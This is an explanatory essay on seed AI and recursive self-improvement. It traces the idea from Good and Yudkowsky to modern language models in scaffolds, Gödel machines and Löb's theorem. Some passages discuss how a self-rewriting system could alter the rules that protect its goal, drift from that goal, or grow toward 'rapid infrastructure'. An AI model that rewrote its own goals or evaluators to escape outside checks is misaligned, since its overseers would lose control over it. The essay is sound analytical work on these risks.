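# Seed AI: what a minimal self-improving system would need, and whether work on hardware and methods would bring it sooner

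## What is a seed AI?

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that starts with modest ability, understands its own design, and rewrites that design to become more capable, including at further rewriting. Its makers write the first version, and the program does most of the later development. Writers on the subject call this process recursive self-improvement. A seed AI is one proposed way to start an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. The term "seed AI" dates from the late 1990s, but the argument behind it is more than thirty years older.

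### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described an early version of the idea in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever before after that, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

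The most often quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

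The first step of this argument is fairly secure. If people built the first such machine, and it designs better than people do, then it should be able to design something better than itself. The later steps need an extra premise, because even if each machine is cleverer than its predecessor, each improvement may be harder to make than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Chalmers's proof that the chain leads to superintelligence assumes this thesis, as Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Good did not defend the thesis either.

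Good also set a high starting point for self-improvement. In both essays, people do all the work until the machine equals or exceeds the best human minds, and only then does it take over its own design. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, he called it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. It did not, and neither did the machine predicted for 1978. These failed predictions don't affect the logic of the argument, but they are a reason to distrust anyone's sense of how hard the starting point is to reach.

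### Where the term came from

The seed AI idea starts the self-improvement loop earlier, with a program less able than its programmers. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had proposed in order to build a seed AI. In November 1999 a correspondent on a mailing list dismissed "seed AI" as an analogy with the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, replied that he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it reaches either the limit of the available hardware or the intelligence needed to create what he called "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology, with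 which it could presumably build whatever it needed next. He added that the AI must be self-aware, but only in the sense of having a model of itself, and he made no claim about conscious experience.

Yudkowsky's claim to have coined the term "seed AI" looks sound, though nobody seems to have contested it very hard. A correspondent recalled a discussion of "seed AI" on a philosophy list about eight months earlier, and had taken it for another name for artificial life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, replied that he had published the term before that discussion, and that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning. Archived posts support his dating. In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished document with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. In May 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI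 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) advertised a new version as an account of how to build a self-improving or "seed" AI.

The definition has since drifted. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. It said this approach does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement works only once the program has some intelligence to work with. The young AI works on small parts of itself, and programmers supply the measures of success. The entry on the discussion site LessWrong instead defines a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence (a program able to reason across many fields, as people can) that probably starts with "minimal intelligence" and rewrites itself without human intervention. A reader who knew only this entry might expect a tiny program that needs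 no help from people.

### Learning, self-modification and recursion

Many programs already change themselves in some way, but very few are candidates for a seed AI. To distinguish the cases, suppose a program, P, takes a description of a task, such as sorting a list of names, and writes a program that does it.

P might learn by recording which coding tricks have produced fast programs and favouring those tricks in future. After a thousand tasks, its sorting programs run noticeably faster. But the rules P uses to keep the record and pick a trick are still the ones its programmers wrote. This is improvement within a fixed design, and it tends to slow down. Yampolskiy puts genetic algorithms, which tune their settings against a well-understood measure of success, in this category, and notes that the easy gains come first and the later ones are rarer and smaller.

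P might instead modify itself. For example, someone could give P its own source code and ask for a faster program that does the same job. P then writes a new version, P′, that runs in half the time. This single self-modification is useful, but not all self-modifications are. Some computer viruses repeatedly rewrite their own code only to look different to antivirus software, and the changes don't make them better at anything.

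For self-improvement to be recursive, P′ has to be better than P at improving P′. Speed alone helps a little, since P′ reaches its next idea in half the time, but P would have reached the same ideas anyway. Suppose instead that P noticed how much time it wasted trying tricks in a fixed order, and gave P′ a way to plan its search. P′ might then find a reorganisation of its own memory that P could not have found in a century. If that reorganisation makes a further discovery possible, the process is recursive, and it stays recursive as long as each version can find something the previous one could not.

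Running an optimising compiler on itself looks like recursive self-improvement but mostly is not. Such a compiler translates source code into machine instructions and makes the resulting program faster. Since the compiler is also a program, it can speed itself up. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain falls to zero. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the pattern is general. The compiler has a fixed set of optimisations, and running it on itself applies them to its own code without adding any new ones.

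Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, tried to make the idea exact, and Yampolskiy gives his definition. Take a goal G, a function that assigns a number to each possible output of a program, with higher numbers for better outputs. Reserve one special input, −1, as the request for a successor. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving with respect to G if

Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i,

and each program in the endless sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … improves on the one before it with respect to G. The definition is strict in demanding that the sequence never end. In another way it is quite weak, because the steps may shrink as fast as they like. Yampolskiy's own description asks for a system that gets better at getting better, with gains that grow over time. A process could meet Mahoney's definition and still amount to very little, so a demonstration of recursion would not by itself be a demonstration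 of an explosion.

Adding hardware does not count as recursive self-improvement either. Almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but that does not make it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy argues that to qualify, a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not just buy more of the existing kind.

### The parts of a modern system

Yudkowsky's definition refers to source code, the text that programmers write in a programming language. In 1999, that was the natural place to look for a program's intelligence. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which generate text, and the source code that runs one is fairly short. Most of what the model can do comes from its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. People don't write these weights and can't read them the way they read a program.

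A separate training program sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. At first the measure is usually how well the model predicts the next piece of existing text. A later stage may use tasks with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and code. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how, in this stage, the model writes its way to an answer, an automatic check marks it right or wrong, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. This corresponds to P learning its tricks in the example, since the weights change a great deal while the training program stays as people wrote it.

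The model often runs inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, a memory and a sequence of steps to follow. A scaffold might prompt the model for code, run the code, return the error messages and prompt the model again. Because the scaffold is source code, a language model can read and rewrite it, much as the 1999 definition describes.

Salvaggio asks the companies now talking about recursive self-improvement what "self" a modern system would improve. Yampolskiy raised a version of this question in 2015, when he noticed that a system might replace nearly all of its own code within a few generations. The answer determines what would count as evidence of self-improvement. A model that rewrites its scaffold changes the most accessible part of itself but leaves its weights alone. If it improves the training program instead, it changes its successor, and the change has no effect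 until somebody pays for a training run. Either change could be a step in a recursive process, and both require an evaluator, which is a proof, test or measurement used to determine whether the change was good.

Researchers usually measure combined progress in hardware and software as effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory doubles its stock of chips and also finds a training method that gets the same result from half the computation, its effective compute quadruples. The two kinds of gain may not be equally easy to get, and one may not be able to substitute for the other indefinitely.

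Nearly all of this runs on machines that descend from a design John von Neumann wrote up in 1945, drawing on work by J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. In the von Neumann architecture, a processor fetches both its instructions and its data from a separate memory. Because instructions are stored in memory like data, a program can read, write and alter programs, which makes compilers possible and would make a self-rewriting AI possible too. On ENIAC, a 1940s machine that people programmed by setting switches and plugging in cables, getting a new program to work could take three weeks. Instructions and data also share one path between memory and processor, so the processor often waits for them to arrive. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck. Non-von Neumann architectures depart from the design, for example by computing inside the memory or by using a physical process to do the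 arithmetic.

### Direct and indirect work

Direct work on a seed AI concerns the program's own design: how it represents its code, how it proposes changes, and what evaluator it uses. Indirect work concerns computers, tools or research methods that could bring a seed AI sooner without changing its design. Examples include a new kind of memory chip, a better programming language, and a more reliable way of running experiments.

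I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that better computers and especially better programming techniques were greatly accelerating research on AI, since programmers could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks. He also suspected that technique might not be enough, and that people might have to build unconventional hardware with something of the structure of a brain, in which many parts work at once. In his 1965 paper, which described an intelligence explosion, he judged it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel".

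Yudkowsky went further and put the indirect work first. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had begun to build his AI, he replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he first had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running it and a programming community capable of coding it. He argued that ordinary software was ceasing to use the full speed of new processors, so customers might stop paying for faster ones, and the machines he needed would then never appear. He wanted word processors and accounting programs to become "scalable", meaning that more computing power would make them qualitatively better as well as faster. Their buyers would then unknowingly finance the hardware for a seed AI. He was designing a new programming language to make this possible.

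Yudkowsky (1999) applied the same thinking to a longer plan in *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed an open-source AI architecture and a commercial industry around it, with the seed AI to follow by 2010 or preferably 2005. In a note added after July 2000, he declared much of this obsolete. He now thought he understood seed AI well enough that a private team might build one with far fewer resources, so this advance in direct work had made much of the indirect work unnecessary. He kept the industry as a fallback. The target dates passed without a seed AI, so we can't tell which plan was better. But his change of plan does show that how valuable indirect work seems depends on what one thinks is missing.

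Yampolskiy uses "indirect" differently, to mean improvement by a team of people and AI systems. A clearer name for this is weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. That would be weak recursion as long as people still choose the work and judge the results.

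### Two claims

The case for a seed AI as something people could hasten rests on two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One idea is that a small system could start the process. Turing proposed in 1950 to build a machine like a child's mind, with little mechanism in it, and to educate it. Von Neumann, in a book published in 1966, held that machines that build machines have a critical size, below which each generation is less complex than its parent and above which it can be more complex. But "small" may mean low in ability or short in code, and a system can be one without being the other. Yudkowsky's plan describes a seed that is "initially dumber than human", yet he expected it to need a very large amount of original programming. Yampolskiy treats both the minimum intelligence and the minimum code length as unknown. He guesses that the minimum intelligence is about the human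 level, without ruling out something lower, and notes that if the minimum program turned out to be very short, a brute-force search might find it.

The other claim is that indirect work would bring a seed AI sooner. For this to be true, a faster chip or better tool has to relieve whatever is holding the direct work back, and do so earlier than ordinary commercial progress would have. If researchers lack computing power, new hardware could help a great deal. If they lack an idea about how a program can understand and judge itself, faster machines would let them test wrong ideas more quickly, which may or may not get them most of the way to a right one.

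## What is the least a seed AI would need?

A seed AI has to examine its own design, propose a change, decide whether the change helps, and repeat the process from the new version. It seems to need seven things to do this: access to its own design, a usable model of how that design works, the skill to propose changes, an evaluator, a goal that survives the changes, a memory of past attempts, and enough computing power to run trials. Not all of these have to be inside the program. People might supply the evaluator, for instance. Much of the disagreement about how small a seed could be is about which of these people are willing to leave outside the program.

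### What the loop depends on

To become a seed AI, P, the program that writes other programs to order, must be able to read its own design and write a new one. Yudkowsky's 1999 definition required access to both source code and architecture. If P can read its design but not rewrite it, it can only suggest changes for a person to make. If P can rewrite its list of coding tricks but not the routine that chooses among them, it will eventually stop improving, once it has the best list that routine can use. The form of the design matters too. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky warned of "opacity", which arises when programmers give an AI knowledge in a form that its own processes can't modify. He wanted the AI to create as much of its knowledge as possible, because it could then revise what it had made.

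Besides access, P needs a model of itself that is good enough to predict what a change will do. Most changes to a working program break it, and without such a model P could only change itself at random, so access would not be much use. Yudkowsky described how such a model might develop in an imaginary AI called Aisa. Aisa first notices when it uses a particular rule of thumb, then learns to predict when it will use the rule and what will follow. Eventually it acts on such predictions, for example by giving more computing power to a process that tends to produce useful ideas.

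The model can't be a complete copy of the system. Yampolskiy points out that a system would need all of its memory to model itself fully, leaving no room to record the result. A usable self-model would instead be a pattern, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) as a process that approximately produces something and is simpler than that thing. For example, a record of how long each of P's routines takes leaves out nearly everything about P, yet it shows which routine to speed up. It would not help P find a better way to plan. Deeper changes need a more detailed model, and Yampolskiy worries that the intelligence needed to understand a system may grow exponentially with the system's complexity. If it does, a system that understood itself completely at the start could lose that ability as it improved.

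P also needs to be able to think of changes worth trying, and Yudkowsky described how this skill might grow. At the lowest level, an AI can rewrite code without changing the method it carries out, as a compiler does. A better AI knows what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one method with another that does the same job. A still better one can relate a method to some measure of how well it helps the AI think, so it can invent and test methods. At the highest level he listed, the AI understands how all its parts combine to produce intelligence, and can invent a process that adds to that intelligence. In 2002, he thought that no existing AI could work out on its own that two methods did the same job. Language models now replace one method with another on request. But he also warned, and it remains true, that an AI able to invent methods may not invent better ones than its programmers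 did.

After P makes a change, it needs an evaluator to determine whether to keep it. Suppose P′ "sorts" any list of names instantly by returning an empty list. If P can measure speed but can't check that the output still contains the names, it will keep the change, and every later version will inherit it. P could check its changes with proofs or tests, though each has its own difficulties.

The evaluator applies a goal, and that goal must stay the same as P changes itself. Otherwise P might shorten "fast and correct" to "fast", make the next version produce nonsense more quickly, and count that as progress. Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement would then no longer apply, because it scores every version against the same function G. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of the program, such as its encoded goals and its verification module, may have to stay the same in every generation,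 as some stretches of DNA do across related species. Locking these parts would protect the goal but remove some of P's access, so P could not improve its evaluator even when the evaluator was limiting its progress.

Without a record of past attempts, P could get stuck at its first failure, because if it always makes the same proposal in the same situation, it will keep proposing the same bad change. Random proposals would avoid this, but P would waste trials on changes it had already rejected. P should also keep its old versions. Yampolskiy notes that errors that don't affect performance are very hard to detect, and may build up over generations until the program breaks down or misjudges its successors. P would then need an earlier version to go back to.

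The last requirement is computing power for the trials, and the amount depends on what P changes. P can test a new sorting routine in seconds, but a change to a training program may need a whole training run. More computing power can make up for some lack of skill, because P could choose its changes less carefully and try more of them. But Yudkowsky expected programs that search through possibilities for improvements to need exponentially more computing power for steady gains, and he thought the kinds of improvement they could find would stay limited however much they used.

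### A complete mind, however feeble

Yudkowsky thought that even the smallest workable seed would have many parts. He described intelligence as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. Removing someone's heart kills them rather than making them less efficient. He arranged the parts of a mind in five levels. The bottom level is code, the functions and data structures that programmers write, which corresponds to neurons in people. The second is sensory modalities, such as sight, which extract features from raw input and can also run in reverse to produce mental images. The third is concepts, patterns that a mind draws from experience, stores and reuses, such as "triangular" and "light bulb". The fourth is thoughts, which combine concepts into temporary structures, as when someone pictures a triangular light bulb for the first time. The top level is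 deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts explain, predict, plan or design something.

A project that skips a level will have trouble at the levels above it. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who don't know how a processor adds numbers bit by bit and try to build "Artificial Addition" by storing every sum separately. For two 32-bit numbers, their table would need about 18 billion billion entries, while a processor needs only a few rules for combining bits. He thought AI researchers had made a similar mistake when they represented a concept such as "hamburger" by a label linked to other labels, with no sensory modality underneath.

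Even a primitive seed would therefore be complex. Its parts could be crude, but they would all have to be present and work together, as what Yudkowsky called a "complete but imbecilic mind". *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set very modest early targets for such a mind. Its parts should first work separately, then work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had planned in every detail. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that building general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of making a seed AI, with 10% for making it self-improving and 10% for making it "Friendly".

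Yudkowsky did not expect self-improvement to supply the missing 80%, because it would do little at first. Suppose the AI improves the routine that stores its memories. If the programmers then make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it can return to the routine and improve it again, but this second improvement may be too small to make a third possible. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, the programmers' changes will matter far more. He concluded that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

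He saw how an AI might become a useful programmer before it matched people in general intelligence. People have a sense for shapes but no comparable sense for code. If programmers understood sensory modalities well enough to build one for code, the AI might program better than they did while remaining less intelligent overall.

The success of language models counts against this theory's claim that programmers must design the structure of a mind. Their makers trained large networks with a fairly uniform structure on text, without designing separate modalities, concepts and thoughts, and the networks acquired a wide range of abilities. Yudkowsky had criticised AI researchers for looking for a single simple process behind intelligence, yet these abilities came from a simple training process. The theory's claim that a working mind needs a lot of structure has held up better, because training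 puts a great deal of structure into a network's weights.

### How much of itself must it change?

A seed could be much smaller if part of it never had to change. On a mailing list in February 2002, Goertzel compared three kinds of self-modification to changes in a brain. In an ordinary human brain, the low-level learning machinery is fixed, but people learn new ways to learn and to represent knowledge. An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. A more radical brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something else.

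Yudkowsky replied that the ordinary brain was a case of "weak" self-improvement, in which a process of constant power works on a growing store of material. Human culture grows this way, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge while the brains that do the work stay the same. He classed the other two brains as "strong" self-improvement, in which the gains also make the improving process more powerful. (These terms differ from weak and strong recursion, which depend on whether people or the technology do the work.) He warned against using the roughly exponential growth of culture to predict a seed AI, which might improve more slowly than that at first and faster later.

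The size of the seed depends on whether learning on top of a fixed core is enough. If it is, the core can be small and the program never has to understand it; otherwise, the program must understand its own lowest levels. Goertzel admitted that his categories were crude, and language models don't fit them neatly. A model that writes itself better notes is learning on a fixed core, while one that designs a better training algorithm changes only its successor's core.

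Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and their colleagues have worked on systems meant to grow from a small hand-made core. Yampolskiy reports that Nivel and colleagues describe such a system as an autocatalytic set, a collection in which each member can be created by other members. In software, the members might be a rule that builds models from experience, a rule that turns models into plans, and a rule that uses the results to revise the other rules. If any of these were missing, the system could no longer renew itself. The minimum seed would then be the smallest set that can renew itself, and experience would supply the rest. The designers may exempt some elements from modification. Nivel and Thórisson also hold that such a system must develop its programs by experiment, because proving them correct in advance is intractable.

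This approach explains how a seed could be both small and complete, but not how capable the system would become. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

### Could a search find a very small one?

Yampolskiy suggests a brute-force search for a tiny seed, which would not require anyone to understand how the seed worked. The method he describes uses Levin search, which considers every possible string of code up to some length and selects one that provably gives an improvement. In theory it is bound to find a better program if one exists, but he accepts that it isn't feasible in practice.

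There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A machine that tested a billion billion per second would get through all the 80-bit strings in two weeks. The 100-bit strings would take about 40,000 years, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. Real tests would be much slower. A seed with little built-in knowledge might need a long upbringing before it showed any promise, and Yampolskiy notes that a human baby takes decades to reach adult performance.

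Human DNA gives a rough idea of how large a general learner might be. Yudkowsky put its size at 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. That is modest by the standards of modern software, although DNA also needs a living cell to read it and years of experience to supply what it doesn't specify. There is plenty of room for a small seed between a dozen characters and six billion bits, but brute force can explore only the very bottom of that range.

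Yampolskiy guesses that a seed AI would need roughly human-level intelligence, but he gives a reason to think it may need more. Programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and they haven't worked out how it produces their intelligence. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, although people can read DNA, they can't easily rewrite a living brain, and each trial of a new design would take about twenty years. Programmers may be held back by a lack of access and quick trials rather than a lack of intelligence.

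### Is there a threshold of ability?

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with universal computers, each of which can compute whatever the others can, given enough time and memory.

A fast program need not be universal. Hall calculated that if computers kept improving at their historical rate, a human-level program would run a thousand times faster after ten years and could take a college course in ten minutes. There might still be things it could never understand. A system that can build its equal need not be universal either. People might one day build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and it might be that neither they nor the AI could build anything more intelligent.

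Much of the direct evidence is against universality. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the open-ended learning that AI researchers wanted, but they stopped making progress after a promising start. There is also a theoretical objection, which is that every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a learner with a weak bias can't handle large problems.

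Hall replies that evolution also works by search, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. He finds the example of science most compelling. Individual scientists become set in their ways and eventually die, yet science as a whole has no apparent upper limit. If people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them that works as science does. Hall suspects that the average person falls just below universality. He puts research scientists at an IQ of about 140, while admitting that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. His minimum for unlimited self-improvement is therefore a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist.

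Science has advanced without any change to the human brain, so it is a clear case of what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement. It is some evidence that minds like ours can go on learning together indefinitely, but not that they can redesign themselves. A community of AIs might also be less varied than a community of scientists. Hall answers the objection about bias by saying that people's biases differ, so somebody eventually has the right one, but a thousand copies of one program would share the same bias.

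He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Instead, programming has been one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems have taken on in earnest. Programming is the skill a seed AI most needs. It seems to have come earlier than he thought, and a community of scientists may not be necessary to get started.

### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, preprint, July 2026) looks for the threshold in a program's structure instead of its ability. It starts from von Neumann's critical size for machines that build machines. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself, which it used both as instructions for building its offspring and as something to copy and pass on. Programs can do something similar. A quine is a program that prints its own source code,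 and it can be a single line of Python.

Zhang and colleagues replace copying with simulation. Their program, e, consists of a body that does the work and an encoded description of that body. It uses the description to recover its own source code. It then simulates its own run for at most T steps (written f_T), evaluates the result (V), and modifies the code accordingly (M). The output is a successor,

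e′ = M(V(f_T(e))),

which runs in its place. The "introspection threshold conjecture" holds that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure.

The main text of the preprint gives another equation, derived from Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that certain self-referring programs exist. Taken literally, that equation makes the program and its modified version compute the same function, so the modification would not change what the program does. Defining e′ as the program's output, as above, avoids this problem.

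In support of the conjecture, Zhang and colleagues prove that any finite system capable of "complete" self-modification must contain a body, a description of it, and an interpreter that reads the description. The proof assumes that nobody supplies the system with its own code (self-containment) and that the system computes each change itself, which rules out random mutation (directedness). The second assumption is reasonable for a seed AI, which is supposed to choose its own improvements.

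Self-containment is harder to justify. Many programs can open their own source code file, so they don't need to contain a description of themselves. Zhang and colleagues reply that a program which gets its code from outside is not autonomous. But every program depends on a computer to run it, and it isn't clear why relying on an outside file should matter more than relying on a processor.

"Complete" is also a very strong condition. By their definition, the system must be able to write any content in any region of its code and still have the same ability afterwards. No program can literally do this, because it would have to keep that ability even after overwriting all of its code with blanks. Even on a more generous reading, a self-improving system wouldn't need to be complete, since it could leave a small core alone and improve everything else for a long time. The theorem is about total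 self-rewriting, and the conjecture goes well beyond it.

This structure also achieves little by itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with the structure can turn itself into any other program, but their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that runs through all possible strings in order. The program reaches a good design only because it eventually tries every design. They acknowledge that the structure does not guarantee better performance, and they leave the smallest architecture that would meet their criteria as an open problem. A program could probably have the self-referential structure and very little intelligence, since a quine can be very short.

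A program that can rewrite every part of itself can rewrite any rule its makers included to protect its goal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only something outside the program can enforce such a rule unconditionally.

### A language model with a scaffold

The obvious modern candidate for a seed is a language model in a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues survey several self-modifying systems of this kind. STOP, the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine work on the code around the model, while other systems change prompts, stored skills or weights. A language model that can rewrite its scaffold meets the seven requirements only in part:

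| Requirement | What the system has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It can read and rewrite its scaffold | Demonstrated access to its own weights, and control over them |
| Self-model | It can read the scaffold's code and predict some of its own behaviour | An account of how its weights produce that behaviour |
| Skill | It can write and revise programs | Reliable foresight about the effects of deeper changes |
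| Evaluator | It can run tests that people have written | Reliable judgement without outside feedback |
| Goal | A prompt or scaffold states one | Protection, if the system can edit that text |
| Memory | Files and archived versions | Room to consider all of it at once |
| Computing | Its operators' machines | A supply of its own |

The evidence on self-models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a separately trained model did. Song and colleagues studied 21 models and found no sign of such privileged access.

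A model's access to its own weights is a bigger gap, because they are orders of magnitude larger than the text it can take in at once. The Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites its scaffold but not its model.

Such a system is minimal if "minimal" refers to what its makers still have to add. Every proposed seed depends on something that already exists. Von Neumann's machine floated among ready-made parts, and DNA needs a cell. Someone who already has a trained model may need to write only a short scaffold.

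But the scaffold does very little without the model, and it can't recreate the model by itself, which would take a vast body of human writing and a very expensive training run. A short scaffold that calls a large model is not really a small program, just as a one-line program that calls a large library isn't. Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off in general terms. Including the model in the self-modifying system makes it far more complex, while leaving the model outside keeps the core small but restricts what the system can adapt.

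It seems right to count the model as part of the seed, because a system that can't improve the source of most of its intelligence will probably be limited by that source. The modern candidate is then far from minimal. A much smaller seed may be possible, since training is one way to produce the necessary structure and nobody has shown that it takes the fewest resources.

People may never need to find the minimum, though. Yampolskiy assumes the seed will be the most intelligent general AI in existence, since otherwise its makers could use a better one. If a seed works mostly because of its training, cheaper computing would make it cheaper even if nobody changed its design.

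## How could a program tell that a change to itself is an improvement?

A seed AI of any size needs a reliable evaluator. When a program P has written a modified version of itself, P′, it could look for a mathematical proof that P′ is better, or it could run both versions on some tasks and compare the results. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody thought to try, but it is very hard to prove anything about most useful changes. Almost any change can be tested, though the results only measure performance on the tasks in the test.

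The advantage of proof is clearest when P makes many changes. Suppose each change that P accepts has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal. After a million changes, there is only about a 37% chance that the goal is intact. If P can prove that each change preserves the goal, it can make any number of changes without damaging the goal, provided the assumptions behind the proofs are true.

### The Gödel machine

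The best-known design that relies on proof is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two main routines: a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, possibly not very well, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites.

The proof searcher begins with a set of axioms, statements that it takes to be true. Some describe the hardware, specifying how each instruction changes the contents of memory. Others describe the program's own initial code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain its own description, as a quine does. There are also axioms about how the environment might respond to the machine's outputs, about rewards and costs, and about arithmetic and probability. The remaining axioms define the goal as a utility function,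 u. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the expected sum of all rewards from the present time, t, until the end of the machine's life, T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward at time t.

The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by fetching an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine observes in its own memory, so it can't add an invalid step. The proof technique also proposes a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. Short proof techniques get most of the running time, but the searcher keeps raising the limits, so longer ones eventually run too.

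The machine rewrites itself when the searcher proves a statement of this form:

u(state at time t₁ if the machine switches) > u(state at time t₁ if it does not).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time. If the check finishes before t₁, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

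Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that a proof that switching is better also proves that switching beats waiting for an alternative. Suppose P finds a sorting routine that would save it an hour over its lifetime, but adopting this routine would stop it from finding another that saves two hours. A greedy program would take the first routine. A Gödel machine would not, because the right-hand side of the inequality is the value of not switching, which includes the value of whatever the machine would find by continuing to search. The rewrite is the best choice given the machine's axioms, utility function and proof searcher, but not necessarily the best possible program. If the machine never finds a proof, it stays as it is.

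Some of these proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the change saves more time than it takes, without calculating its utility with and without the change.

Even so, nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is the amount of computation the search can take. Schmidhuber's initial searcher is optimal only in a sense that ignores constant factors, and the constant is about 10³⁰ if the proof that P needs comes from a proof technique 100 bits long. The machine could use its first discoveries to speed up the rest of the search, but it has to make them with the initial searcher.

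The axioms are a more serious obstacle. P's sorting routine has an exact specification, so P could prove that a new routine gives the same results in half the time. Most changes to a modern AI system can't be proved to be improvements this way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider a coding agent, a language model in a scaffold that lets it edit software. Giving the agent a tool for running tests might help it or confuse it, depending on the model's training, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. P would need a premise about how the model behaves, and the obvious way to get one is to test the model.

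Bill Hibbard objected more generally in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because it has to start from assumed probabilities, which are arbitrary. This seems right, and it suggests that proof is most useful for claims about code alone.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. He says this should not worry us, because people can't do much either if no proof exists. But engineers adopt unproved improvements all the time, and most of the progress in language models has come from them.

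### Trusting a successor

Even if P were very good at finding proofs, it would have trouble with changes to the part of itself that approves changes. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this difficulty in 2013. They were interested in agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. This is called tiling, as LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains.

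Imagine that P acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and that P′ follows the same rule with the same axioms. P can't check every future action of P′ in advance, because P′ will meet situations that P has not met. P therefore has to trust P′ in general, which means proving that whenever P′ proves an action to be good, the action really is good. Since they share their axioms, P would be proving that its own proofs are reliable. If Prov(X) stands for "there is a proof of X", then P needs to prove

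Prov(X) → X

for every statement X that P′ might rely on.

Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if a system proves Prov(X) → X (if X is provable, then X is true), it also proves X. So the system can show that a proof of X would be trustworthy only if it can already prove X. If it could show this for every X, it could prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

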